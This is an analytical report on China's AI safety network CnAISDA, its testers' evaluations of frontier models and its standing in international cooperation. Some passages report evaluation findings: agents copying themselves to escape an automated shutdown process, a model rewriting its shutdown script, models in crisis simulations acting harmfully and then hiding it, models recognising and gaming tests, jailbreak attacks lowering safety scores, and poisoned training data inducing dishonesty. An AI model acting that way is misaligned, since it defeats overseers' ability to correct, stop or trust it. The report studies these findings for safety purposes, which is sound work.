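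No model crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, but did not show that these models had crossed it. To settle this, they would have needed to study in more detail how an attacker might use a model. They also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

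In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and revised five of the seven areas. They did not reassess biology and chemistry, the area with the most serious open question.

The best-documented new result concerns cyberattacks. The researchers set 32 tasks in four groups: 17 with a single software flaw, seven on networks that mixed vulnerable and safe machines, five that required a chain of attacks, and three behind up-to-date defences. The groups' success rates made up 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent of the total score, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model, with 0.190.

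No model completed the longest chain of attacks. The researchers also wrote that none got past the up-to-date defences, but their results table lists three models as having completed one of the three defended tasks. The mistake does not change which models came first, but it is a reason to check the detailed scores before relying on them.

These findings were soon out of date. The researchers stopped adding models at the end of January 2026, and that spring the British institute found that newer American models could complete its 32-step attack on a corporate network.

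Liu and colleagues also found that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data was flawed. Reasoning models were more persuasive than earlier models. The laboratory developed a training method that made one small model change its opinion about 62 percent less under persuasion.

The researchers used a new test of self-replication on the 2025 models but not on the 13 newer ones. They told each AI agent to keep a service running while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Most agents added more copies in the place where the process was removing them. Only seven of the 21 model versions ever escaped by setting up a separate copy of themselves within the test system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of attempts and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent. Because the agents were carrying out an assigned task, the result is better evidence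 of their ability to copy themselves than of any wish to survive.

The researchers judged the risks "manageable" but no longer gave an overall zone for each area. The laboratory's 2025 results are therefore its latest to show in which areas models crossed a yellow line, and none of those models is near today's frontier.

### CAICT's safety assessments

CAICT tests a wider range of products, with the industry alliance it runs. Its first safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also included questions related to loss of control, such as whether a model sought power or expressed hostility to humanity.

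CAICT's first update of 2025 was much narrower, covering only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* gives the results for 15 models, all of which hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. CAICT also ran a separate set of tests on models that write software. Jeffrey Ding, the American political scientist who writes ChinAI, had overlooked these tests when he took the update as a sign that the programme had shrunk, and he later corrected himself.

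CAICT published the results of those tests in July 2025. The tests covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The 11 models rated medium or high all came from companies that had signed the industry's safety commitments seven months earlier.

CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning. CAICT called this a new type of content risk because checking only the final answer would miss it. In another test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. Researchers at Peking University, another member of the association, found inputs that made R1 reason without stopping.

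For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their products, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards. The categories ranged from models and development platforms to AI smartphones and the use of AI agents in security testing. The certificates probably encourage companies to take part, because they help sell products. But a company that expects a poor result can choose not to register, so the most dangerous model in a given year may not be tested.

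### Zeng Yi's benchmark and a study of simulated crises

Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tests for risks closer to those that worried the association's founders. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers 94 dimensions of risk. It starts with seven basic pillars of safety and adds AI in robots and other machines, AI in scientific research, social and environmental harm, catastrophic and existential risks, and eight industries in which AI failures could be serious.

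Zeng's group tested more than 20 leading models and found weaknesses in many areas. The problems were greatest in AI agents that take risky actions on their own, scientific research, robots, social harms, and catastrophic and existential risks. The benchmark is broad, which helps in finding neglected problems, but it has no equivalent of Shanghai's yellow lines, so it is harder to tell from a score when somebody should act.

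The benchmark is only loosely linked to the association, since Zeng belonged to CnAISDA through CASIA, not through his Beijing institute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a World Internet Conference report that he co-led, lists his affiliations as the Beijing institute and Renmin University and does not mention CASIA.

Researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute studied whether an AI agent would do something catastrophic if it thought its task required it. They ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading models made decisions in situations such as a war or a pandemic. Xu Wei, one of CnAISDA's leading experts, was a senior author of the paper, which appeared in March 2025, a month after the association launched in Paris.

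Many of the models took harmful actions without any malicious instruction, and some then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous and deceptive, according to Concordia AI's summary. If this pattern held for later models, companies could not count on general progress to make their AI agents safer.

Simulations are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in real use, because the model may treat them as fiction. This problem has grown since 2025. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good result now needs more checking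 than it did when the Tsinghua group ran its simulations.

### An outside test of DeepSeek

In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek, a leading developer, had commissioned. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The assessment compares the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

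DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It outperformed human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests and might make some laboratory problems easier to solve.

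Its safeguards were a bigger concern. When testers adapted their attacks to get around them, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, which are filters placed around a model, restored 18 to 47 points. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advised caution about the shutdown figures because the model often detected that it was being tested.

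DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, so anyone who downloads a copy can run it without filters. The results without guardrails are therefore the better guide to what a malicious user could get from the model.

A week later DeepSeek published its own rules for managing such risks. The company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers and sets out how it approves a release, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Concordia AI's tests cover the same subjects, but DeepSeek itself still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

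### A design or a gap?

Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues, thinks China has deliberately spread testing over laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and developers, as it has spread work in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. Foreign observers have often treated the lack of a single testing agency as a failing, but he thinks they were wrong to look for one. Shanghai builds the technical tools for evaluating models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's group in Beijing work out which risks to evaluate and how to set international standards.

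His best argument is that institutions that train large models, such as Shanghai AI Lab, acquire the skills and resources needed to test advanced AI through that work. Testers need large computing systems, access to a model's internal workings and practical experience of how training changes its behaviour. A new agency would have to hire the same scarce people and would take years to catch up.

Spreading the work across institutions also gives some protection against error, because several of them have tested models from the same companies. If one missed a problem or came under pressure from its sponsor, another might still find it. But this works only if outsiders can compare the results and somebody can act on them.

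| Tester | In CnAISDA? | Access before release | Ties to developers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | No | Companies must submit an assessment before public launch | Regulator | Approved services, not test results |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes | No known legal right | Builds its own models | Named models and scores |
| CAICT | Yes | Depends on companies taking part | Ministry also promotes the industry | Mostly anonymous results |
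| Zeng's Beijing institute | Not by name | No known legal right | Planned a model of its own | Benchmark and overall findings |
| Tsinghua and Qi Zhi | Yes | No known legal right | Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua research | A research paper |
| Concordia AI | No | By agreement with a developer | DeepSeek paid for its evaluation | Named models and findings |

The distributed system has an obvious gap in its legal powers. Triolo himself found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could demand to see an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. The CAC can delay a public launch, but it uses that power mainly to check content.

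The British institute cannot compel companies either. It gets early access because the leading developers agreed to give it, so a Chinese tester could do the same without a new law. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI shows that at least one Chinese company will pay for outside testing. Concordia AI used only the model's ordinary interface, which kept it independent of DeepSeek's engineers but prevented it from examining the model's internal workings.

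Once a model's weights are public, any competent group can test it without permission, which solves part of the problem. The US centre tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). But testing after release is too late to prevent the release of a model with dangerous abilities.

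The association's members have interests and ties that could affect their independence as testers. Shanghai AI Lab competes with some of the companies whose models it tests, and neither of its two lists of tested models includes its own InternLM series. CAICT answers to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, began with technology from Tsinghua. Concordia AI builds no models, but in the month it compared DeepSeek's model with one from Z.AI, it published safety guidelines written with Z.AI.

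None of this shows that anyone altered a result. Shanghai AI Lab gave cautious answers about biology, and CAICT rated models from three important companies as medium or high risk. But the British institute has no model to sell, so it doesn't face the question of whether commercial interests influenced its results. Triolo also argued in Shanghai for independent outside evaluators and regards creating a trusted national capability as the main remaining task.

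The Chinese system is strongest at publishing results, although its members differ in how much they disclose. Shanghai AI Lab names each model and gives its score, so other researchers can challenge the findings. CAICT withholds most model names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models it rated as high risk also worried the testers in Shanghai. Officials probably see more, because people from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security helped write CAICT's 2025 report.

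Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI. A researcher can therefore learn more about the evaluation methods of a Chinese state-backed laboratory than about those of the American government.

Triolo is right that China has real testing skill and that spreading the work across institutions fits the way its government usually operates. There is less evidence that the government divided the work deliberately. No published document assigns the tasks, three bodies have built overlapping benchmarks, and Beijing and Shanghai were rivals before the association existed. Even if the government planned to have many testers, it has not announced what should happen when one of them finds a serious problem.

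### If a member found a dangerous ability

Suppose researchers at Shanghai AI Lab discovered that a Chinese company's model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. If the company had invited them to test the model before release, it could still hold the model back. Without an invitation, they would probably first see the model when it was released to the public.

Their own framework would put such a model in the red zone, which calls for a suspension, but the framework binds nobody outside the laboratory. The researchers could tell the company, which might repair the fault or might suspect the laboratory, a competitor, of exaggerating it. Under the industry's safety commitments, companies promised to test their models but did not promise to withhold one that failed.

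The researchers could also publish the finding, which would put pressure on the company but also show malicious users which model to download. A careful laboratory would probably keep the details private and report the problem to officials.

It is less clear which officials a tester would tell about a dangerous model. Shanghai AI Lab could approach the city government that backs it, and CAICT would go to its ministry. The CAC could order the model's developer to suspend its public chatbot. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, could raise the matter with the security organisations that sit with him on TC260's AI safety group. He would be relying on his personal standing, because no published rule requires the laboratory to report a danger in someone else's model or a regulator to respond.

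China's revised National Emergency Response Plan, from February 2025, gives officials some basis for treating an AI safety incident as an emergency. It lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. In July 2026, speakers at a forum in Shanghai released five pieces of work on AI safety, including rules for grading risks and plans for emergencies, according to Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), which relayed a state television report. These documents could help officials decide how serious an incident is, but they do not create a right to inspect a model.

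The Chinese state might not need a formal power to stop a launch, because companies rarely refuse a direct request from the authorities. Officials had already met large technology firms in 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, and the state owns part of DeepSeek. A warning that reached the right person could stop a launch within days, perhaps faster than in Britain, where ministers would have to rely on persuasion. But this depends on the warning reaching that person, and on that person caring as much about biological risks as about politics.

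If the company had already published the weights, even a quick order would be only partly effective. The company could close its chatbot and remove the files from its website, but it could not recall copies that users had downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, points out that a corrected version helps only if users install it. It therefore recommends that developers of open models act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed ones.

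By then many of the copies would be abroad, and foreign governments would need the warning as much as Chinese ones. CnAISDA's foreign contacts would be a natural way to send it, but the association has not announced a procedure for such warnings.

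## Do other countries' safety institutes work with it?

No foreign AI safety institute has announced a joint test, a joint publication or a written agreement with CnAISDA. Before the launch, DigiChina quoted the association's website as offering to represent China "in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world". By then the institutes had formed a group without China, and most of their contact with Chinese experts has gone through other channels.

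### The network without China

The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. The United States promised the network $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025, according to Singer and colleagues.

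DigiChina reported three explanations that observers had privately offered for China's absence. Chinese officials might have moved too slowly, because of bureaucratic friction or because they had no precedent for such a body. The organisers might have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Beijing might have feared a public refusal.

Elmgren and Guest wrote that week that the organisers had not invited China. Politics is the most likely reason, though the lack of an obvious Chinese delegate made it easier to leave China out. China had no institute and had refused to join the Seoul agreement, but neither fact can fully explain its exclusion. Kenya and Australia had no institutes either, and Kenya had not signed the agreement, yet both countries were invited.

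Some Chinese scholars expected the network to split the world into camps. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Fu Ying's research centre, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, published a preview of it in Chinese. The preview predicted better coordination among the participants, but also that Western countries would share technology and information in an inner circle. Their common testing standards would then become a technical barrier to everyone else. The association did not yet exist, but the centre is now one of the Tsinghua units that help run its events.

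In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its membership has not changed. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members, as did UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

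CnAISDA is not a member. There is no public record that it applied, or that the network invited or refused it. India, which has its own safety institute, is not a member either, so the unchanged membership does not prove that the network made a decision about China in particular.

### What the network does

The network mostly works on methods for testing AI models. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise on testing models in different languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property, breaches of privacy, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The list comes from *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*,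 a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim.

In July 2026 the members completed their first guide to good practice for outside testers. It explains how to define what a test is for, choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and record each run. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because poor prompts can lead a tester to conclude wrongly that a model lacks an ability. Separately, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published papers on how to test a whole AI product, what testers should disclose, and what to do first when time and money are short.

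These methods could become the international norm without input from Chinese testers. The American centre would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026).

China's testers still have some access to the results, because the network publishes its guidance and the British institute offers its evaluation software, Inspect, for free. AI Frontiers reported that Shanghai AI Lab, a member of CnAISDA, used Inspect for its 2025 tests. Chinese and British testers' methods can therefore become more alike without formal cooperation.

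### Contact with the association, and contact with others

Most recorded contacts involve an individual, a single member or an organisation outside the association. Several took place before CnAISDA existed.

| Date | Foreign side | Chinese side | Was CnAISDA involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | No, it did not exist yet |
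| November 2024 | The network's institutes, in San Francisco | Individual experts | No, it did not exist yet |
| November–December 2024 | Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA | BAAI, a future member | No, it did not exist yet |
| Spring 2025 | Scientists at a conference in Singapore | Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Concordia AI | Not by name |
| 20 May 2025 | British officials | Five Chinese ministries and agencies | Not by name |
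| 2026 | IMDA | Concordia AI, not a member | No |
| July 2026 | Foreign delegates and embassy officials at WAIC | The association | Yes, as organiser |

The July 2026 meeting is the best evidence of contact with the association itself, though the account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance does not show that any foreign guests came from a safety institute.

The work with Singapore was the most practical. In late 2024 IMDA brought together 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four AI models, one from Singapore and the others from Anthropic, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere. BAAI was the Chinese partner and tested in English and Chinese. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports 1,335 successful attempts to draw out a biased answer in half a day, 86 percent of them with a single prompt. The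 testers acted as ordinary users, not attackers, and a question such as which Chinese city was the richest could be enough to get a biased answer.

This was joint testing with a future member of the association, but it covered stereotypes rather than weapons or loss of control. The partners from Japan and South Korea were a university and a company, not those countries' safety institutes.

The next round, in 2026, tested whether AI applications leak private data. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part, and the Chinese partner was now Concordia AI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists Japan's AI Safety Institute among the other partners, and the French and South Korean institutes among the observers. So a Chinese organisation took part alongside three of the network's institutes, but it was neither CnAISDA nor one of its members. IMDA has not explained why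 it replaced BAAI. BAAI was by then on an American blacklist, which could have caused difficulties for Google, one of the exercise's supporters, but this is a guess.

Britain has dealt with China through ministries. On 20 May 2025 the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI, in Beijing. An arms control official from the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, which included officials from the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration and the science and industry ministries. A Foreign Office director led the British side, which included officials from the department that runs the AI Security Institute. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), that frontier safety might have come up, but it could not confirm this because Britain had published no account and the Chinese account was brief.

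Since then, Britain's new partnerships have been with other countries. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A month later the British and Australian institutes agreed to track frontier AI together, including its use in cyberattacks, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). CnAISDA has no agreement of this kind with anyone.

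### What the American blacklist forbids

In March 2025, six weeks after the association launched, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations it considers a threat to American national security or foreign policy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI and one Beijing company were added because they had tried to obtain American products to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

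BAAI said it was "shocked" that a "private non-profit scientific research institution" could be on the list and asked Washington to withdraw the decision, which it said had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BAAI depends on government money, so "private" is a generous description. The US government has not published the evidence for its military claim.

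Because BAAI is on the list, anyone who wants to send it an item covered by American export rules must first get a licence, which officials refuse by default. These items include software and technical knowledge as well as hardware such as chips. The licence requirement also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, so it can affect institutes outside the United States.

The listing does not forbid conversation, so a foreign researcher can attend BAAI's conference, read its papers or discuss policy with its staff. A harder case would be an American tester explaining unpublished methods in detail to a BAAI engineer. According to AI Frontiers, the boundary is not entirely clear for a subject as technical as AI, and a listing is sure to have "a chilling effect". A cautious lawyer at a government institute would probably advise against any technical meeting.

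BAAI is the only CnAISDA member known to be on the US Entity List. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that Washington added nobody between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest such pause since 2008, and links the pause to the trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that it suspected of diverting AI chips to China. None of the seven, which are named in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), belongs to CnAISDA.

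The association is not on the list, and BAAI's entry does not automatically cover its fellow members. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The government suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Even if the rule returned, it would probably not apply to CnAISDA, because BAAI is one participant in an unregistered network and does not own it.

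The listing will be hard to undo because the committee that decides can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury.

An American or British institute could avoid the problem by working with Tsinghua or CAICT. No institute has announced such work, which suggests that the listing is not the main obstacle.

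### The fear of passing on dangerous knowledge

Safety test materials can contain dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers need questions about the hardest steps, correct answers to compare with the model's, and experts who can recognise a useful reply. A foreign government could use the same material in a weapons programme. Capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, creates a second risk because the same methods may help the developer improve the model.

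Western institutes worry about sharing sensitive information even when China is not involved. In its 2026 paper, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but also for withholding data on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, along with the most effective ways of getting round safeguards. It wanted to prevent misuse and stop test questions from leaking into training data.

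Military rivalry makes the concern stronger with China. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) supported British talks with Beijing but warned that technical exchanges on safety might improve China's AI. He thought Britain had the expertise to vet such exchanges and should not be deterred by their complexity. Singer and colleagues found the same fear among American policymakers in 2025, when Congress was considering proposals to restrict AI research with China.

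Singer saw less risk in other kinds of cooperation. He recommended agreements on handling emergencies, a common framework for what developers must show before they deploy a dangerous model, and independent research on checking such claims. None of these requires either side to hand over a list of pathogen questions. Elmgren and Guest also thought that CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could give foreign institutes useful information about how China measures the risk of biological weapons.

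Andrew Yao seemed to answer this concern at the association's July 2026 meeting. He said that open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat build trust, and that isolation cannot make AI safe. But openness works best for less sensitive tests. Publishing the most revealing biological questions would help attackers, and developers could train models on the answers to get misleadingly high or low scores.

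Dong Ting, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that published the 2024 preview, proposed a way round this a month later. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) complained that access to the strongest American models depends more on political camps than on safety records. She cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company at first gave only to selected institutions. She suggested that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere agree on what to test and what evidence to demand before release, and that independent parties run the tests. Cryptography could prove to outsiders that a test took place without revealing the model's inner workings.

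This could reassure developers who fear for their trade secrets. It helps less with dangerous questions, because somebody must still write them and the parties must trust whoever does. Dong accepted that the origin of test data would remain contentious and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Her proposal is still a research programme, and an institute could not yet sign up to it.

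### The scientists' own dialogues

Several of the association's leading people met Western scientists long before it existed, above all at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It has produced five statements:

- Oxford, 2023: governments should register powerful models and require audits.
- Beijing, 2024: AI developers should not cross certain red lines.
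- Venice, 2024: countries should agree on emergency procedures, demand evidence of safety for risky models, and pay for independent research on verification.
- Shanghai, 2025: countries need verifiable red lines against deception and loss of control.
- London, 2026: states should act together against AI-aided cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

Yao has been an organiser throughout. Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements, and Zeng Yi signed more than one.

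The London statement is more urgent and narrower than the Shanghai one. Its signatories warned that within a year, on current trends, small groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states now have, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories' priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models, and building up the ability to test them. The statement includes loss of control, the main concern in Shanghai, among the broader challenges for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

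The change may make official cooperation easier, because no government wants criminals to have such tools. It also matches what Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to Chinese regulators in 2026, who advised that joint work on misuse had better prospects than joint work on loss of control.

In some ways the scientists have gone further in these meetings than under the association's name. The Shanghai statement called for red lines that countries could verify, while the association's founding initiative included no method of verification. Scientists who sign as individuals commit nobody else, so they can be specific more easily. But their statements can achieve less because no ministry has to respond to them.

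### AIR Net

In October 2025 Zeng helped start another international group, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which he chairs with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The network belongs to the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a group of scientific bodies linked to China's Belt and Road programme of overseas investment.

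Eleven of AIR Net's 30 expert members come from CnAISDA member institutions: Tsinghua, Peking University, CASIA, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. Wei Kai and Xu Wei are among the 11, and Xue Lan sits on the advisory board. Including Zeng, four of CnAISDA's seven leaders take part in AIR Net. The foreign experts work at universities and think tanks in cities such as Munich, Moscow and Porto Alegre, and none lists a government safety institute as an affiliation.

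AIR Net's opening statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), is much more general than those of IDAIS. It asks researchers to think long-term, warn of ethical risks, advise policymakers and help the public understand AI, but does not mention red lines or model testing. AIR Net's advantage is its reach, with members from Brazil, Russia, Turkey and the Gulf as well as Western Europe. It plans regular meetings and joint scientific reports.

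### What the association adds

Before CnAISDA existed, Elmgren and Guest listed three ways the lack of a Chinese institute made cooperation harder. Foreign partners had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations mattered. No single body had an official mandate to manage competing interests within China. There was also no set procedure for bringing senior officials into a decision.

The association has partly solved the problem of whom foreign institutes should contact. They now have an address at Tsinghua and a list of eight bodies that the government accepts as partners, though anyone who wants to discuss Shanghai AI Lab's test results still has to go to Shanghai. The association has made less progress on settling differences among its members, for which it has no known staff, and on taking foreign proposals to ministries, for which it has not published a procedure.

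The scientists' dialogues cannot offer official standing. Yao can speak only for himself in London, but in Shanghai the association's organisers could say that it represented China, and embassy officials came to listen. That is useful to a foreign government that wants more than a private conversation but is not ready for formal talks. This advantage has mattered little so far, because Britain could talk to Chinese ministries directly and Singapore could find its own Chinese partners.

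The association's experts do not always work under its name. Tsinghua University's account of the Safe AI Forum's March 2026 visit describes a seminar with Yao and his College of AI without mentioning CnAISDA, although Xue's institute did mention it.

CnAISDA would be more useful if the network opened its meetings to China, because the organisers would then need a single body to invite. The safest place to start would be testing in Mandarin and Cantonese, which the network has already done without China. Native speakers could help judge the answers, and ordinary questions about crime or privacy would not reveal how to build weapons. CnAISDA could send testers from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab to avoid the issue of BAAI's listing.

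## Which other bodies now speak for China on AI?

When CnAISDA launched, China had few other ways to take part in global discussions of AI safety. It was outside the network of safety institutes, and it had held no formal talks on AI risks with the United States since May 2024. By the autumn of 2026 the government had founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai, with the foreign minister signing for China, and had opened talks with Washington, with a vice premier leading the Chinese delegation.

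### From an action plan to a world organisation

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in July 2025, where the association held its plenary. According to Concordia AI, he said that humans should always control AI, called AI an international public good, and promised to help developing countries build their own capacity. He also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

The government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference, five months after the association presented its six-point initiative in Paris. According to Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, the plan's 13 points range from developing AI and its infrastructure to norms for using it.

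President Xi Jinping and a vice foreign minister promoted the proposed organisation abroad later that year, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that there were still few details. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China.

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote international cooperation and governance and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The Foreign Ministry had earlier described the proposal as a response to the wishes of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI.

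Caixin Global lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among WAICO's founding members. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, adds Serbia and Belarus. None of these ten countries belongs to the network of safety institutes. WAICO is outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

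Xi spoke at the conference the next day and mostly promised practical help. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

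Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly gives an institutional form to work China already does with individual countries. She argues that governance is only one of its purposes, though many observers mistake it for a body that sets norms. Little is known about its funding or how it will operate.

### Could WAICO replace the association?

In September 2025, ten months before the signing, the Geopolitechs newsletter predicted that the new organisation, which it called "WAIO", would in effect replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance and become China's counterpart to the British, French and American institutes. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the newsletter expected the Cyberspace Administration of China to concentrate on rules at home while WAIO represented China and its allies abroad,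 including at the UN.

WAICO has an advantage that the association cannot match, because governments belong to it and could adopt a common standard and apply it at home. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS that such institutions gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and coordinating research, and that over time this shapes what other countries regard as good practice. At the conference, Guterres called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, an obvious subject for WAICO's founders to take up. The association discussed mutual recognition at its own meeting that week.

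Blablová also suggested that WAICO could encourage stricter safety testing as leading Chinese models spread. Studies have found some of these models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones.

The comparison with a safety institute is weak, however. WAICO has not announced a testing team, a laboratory or any technical work on frontier models. Its members joined largely for access to AI, and a government that wants cheaper models has little reason to send specialists to Shanghai to discuss loss of control over AI. WAICO also cannot formally speak for China, which is one of its 29 members, even if China turns out to dominate it.

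The timing of the association's latest event also counts against the prediction. On 18 July 2026, two days after the signing, the association held its closed-door meeting in the same city, and its organisers still said it represented China. If the government had wanted WAICO to take over, it could easily have let the association lapse that week. The association's silence since then is weak evidence of decline, because it has been quiet for long periods before.

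Geopolitechs was right that China wanted a body with more authority than a network of scholars. But WAICO has mainly taken on work with developing countries, which was one of the association's six points but received little visible effort from it. WAICO has not yet replaced the association in technical discussions with foreign safety researchers.

### The government talks with the United States

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but they did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

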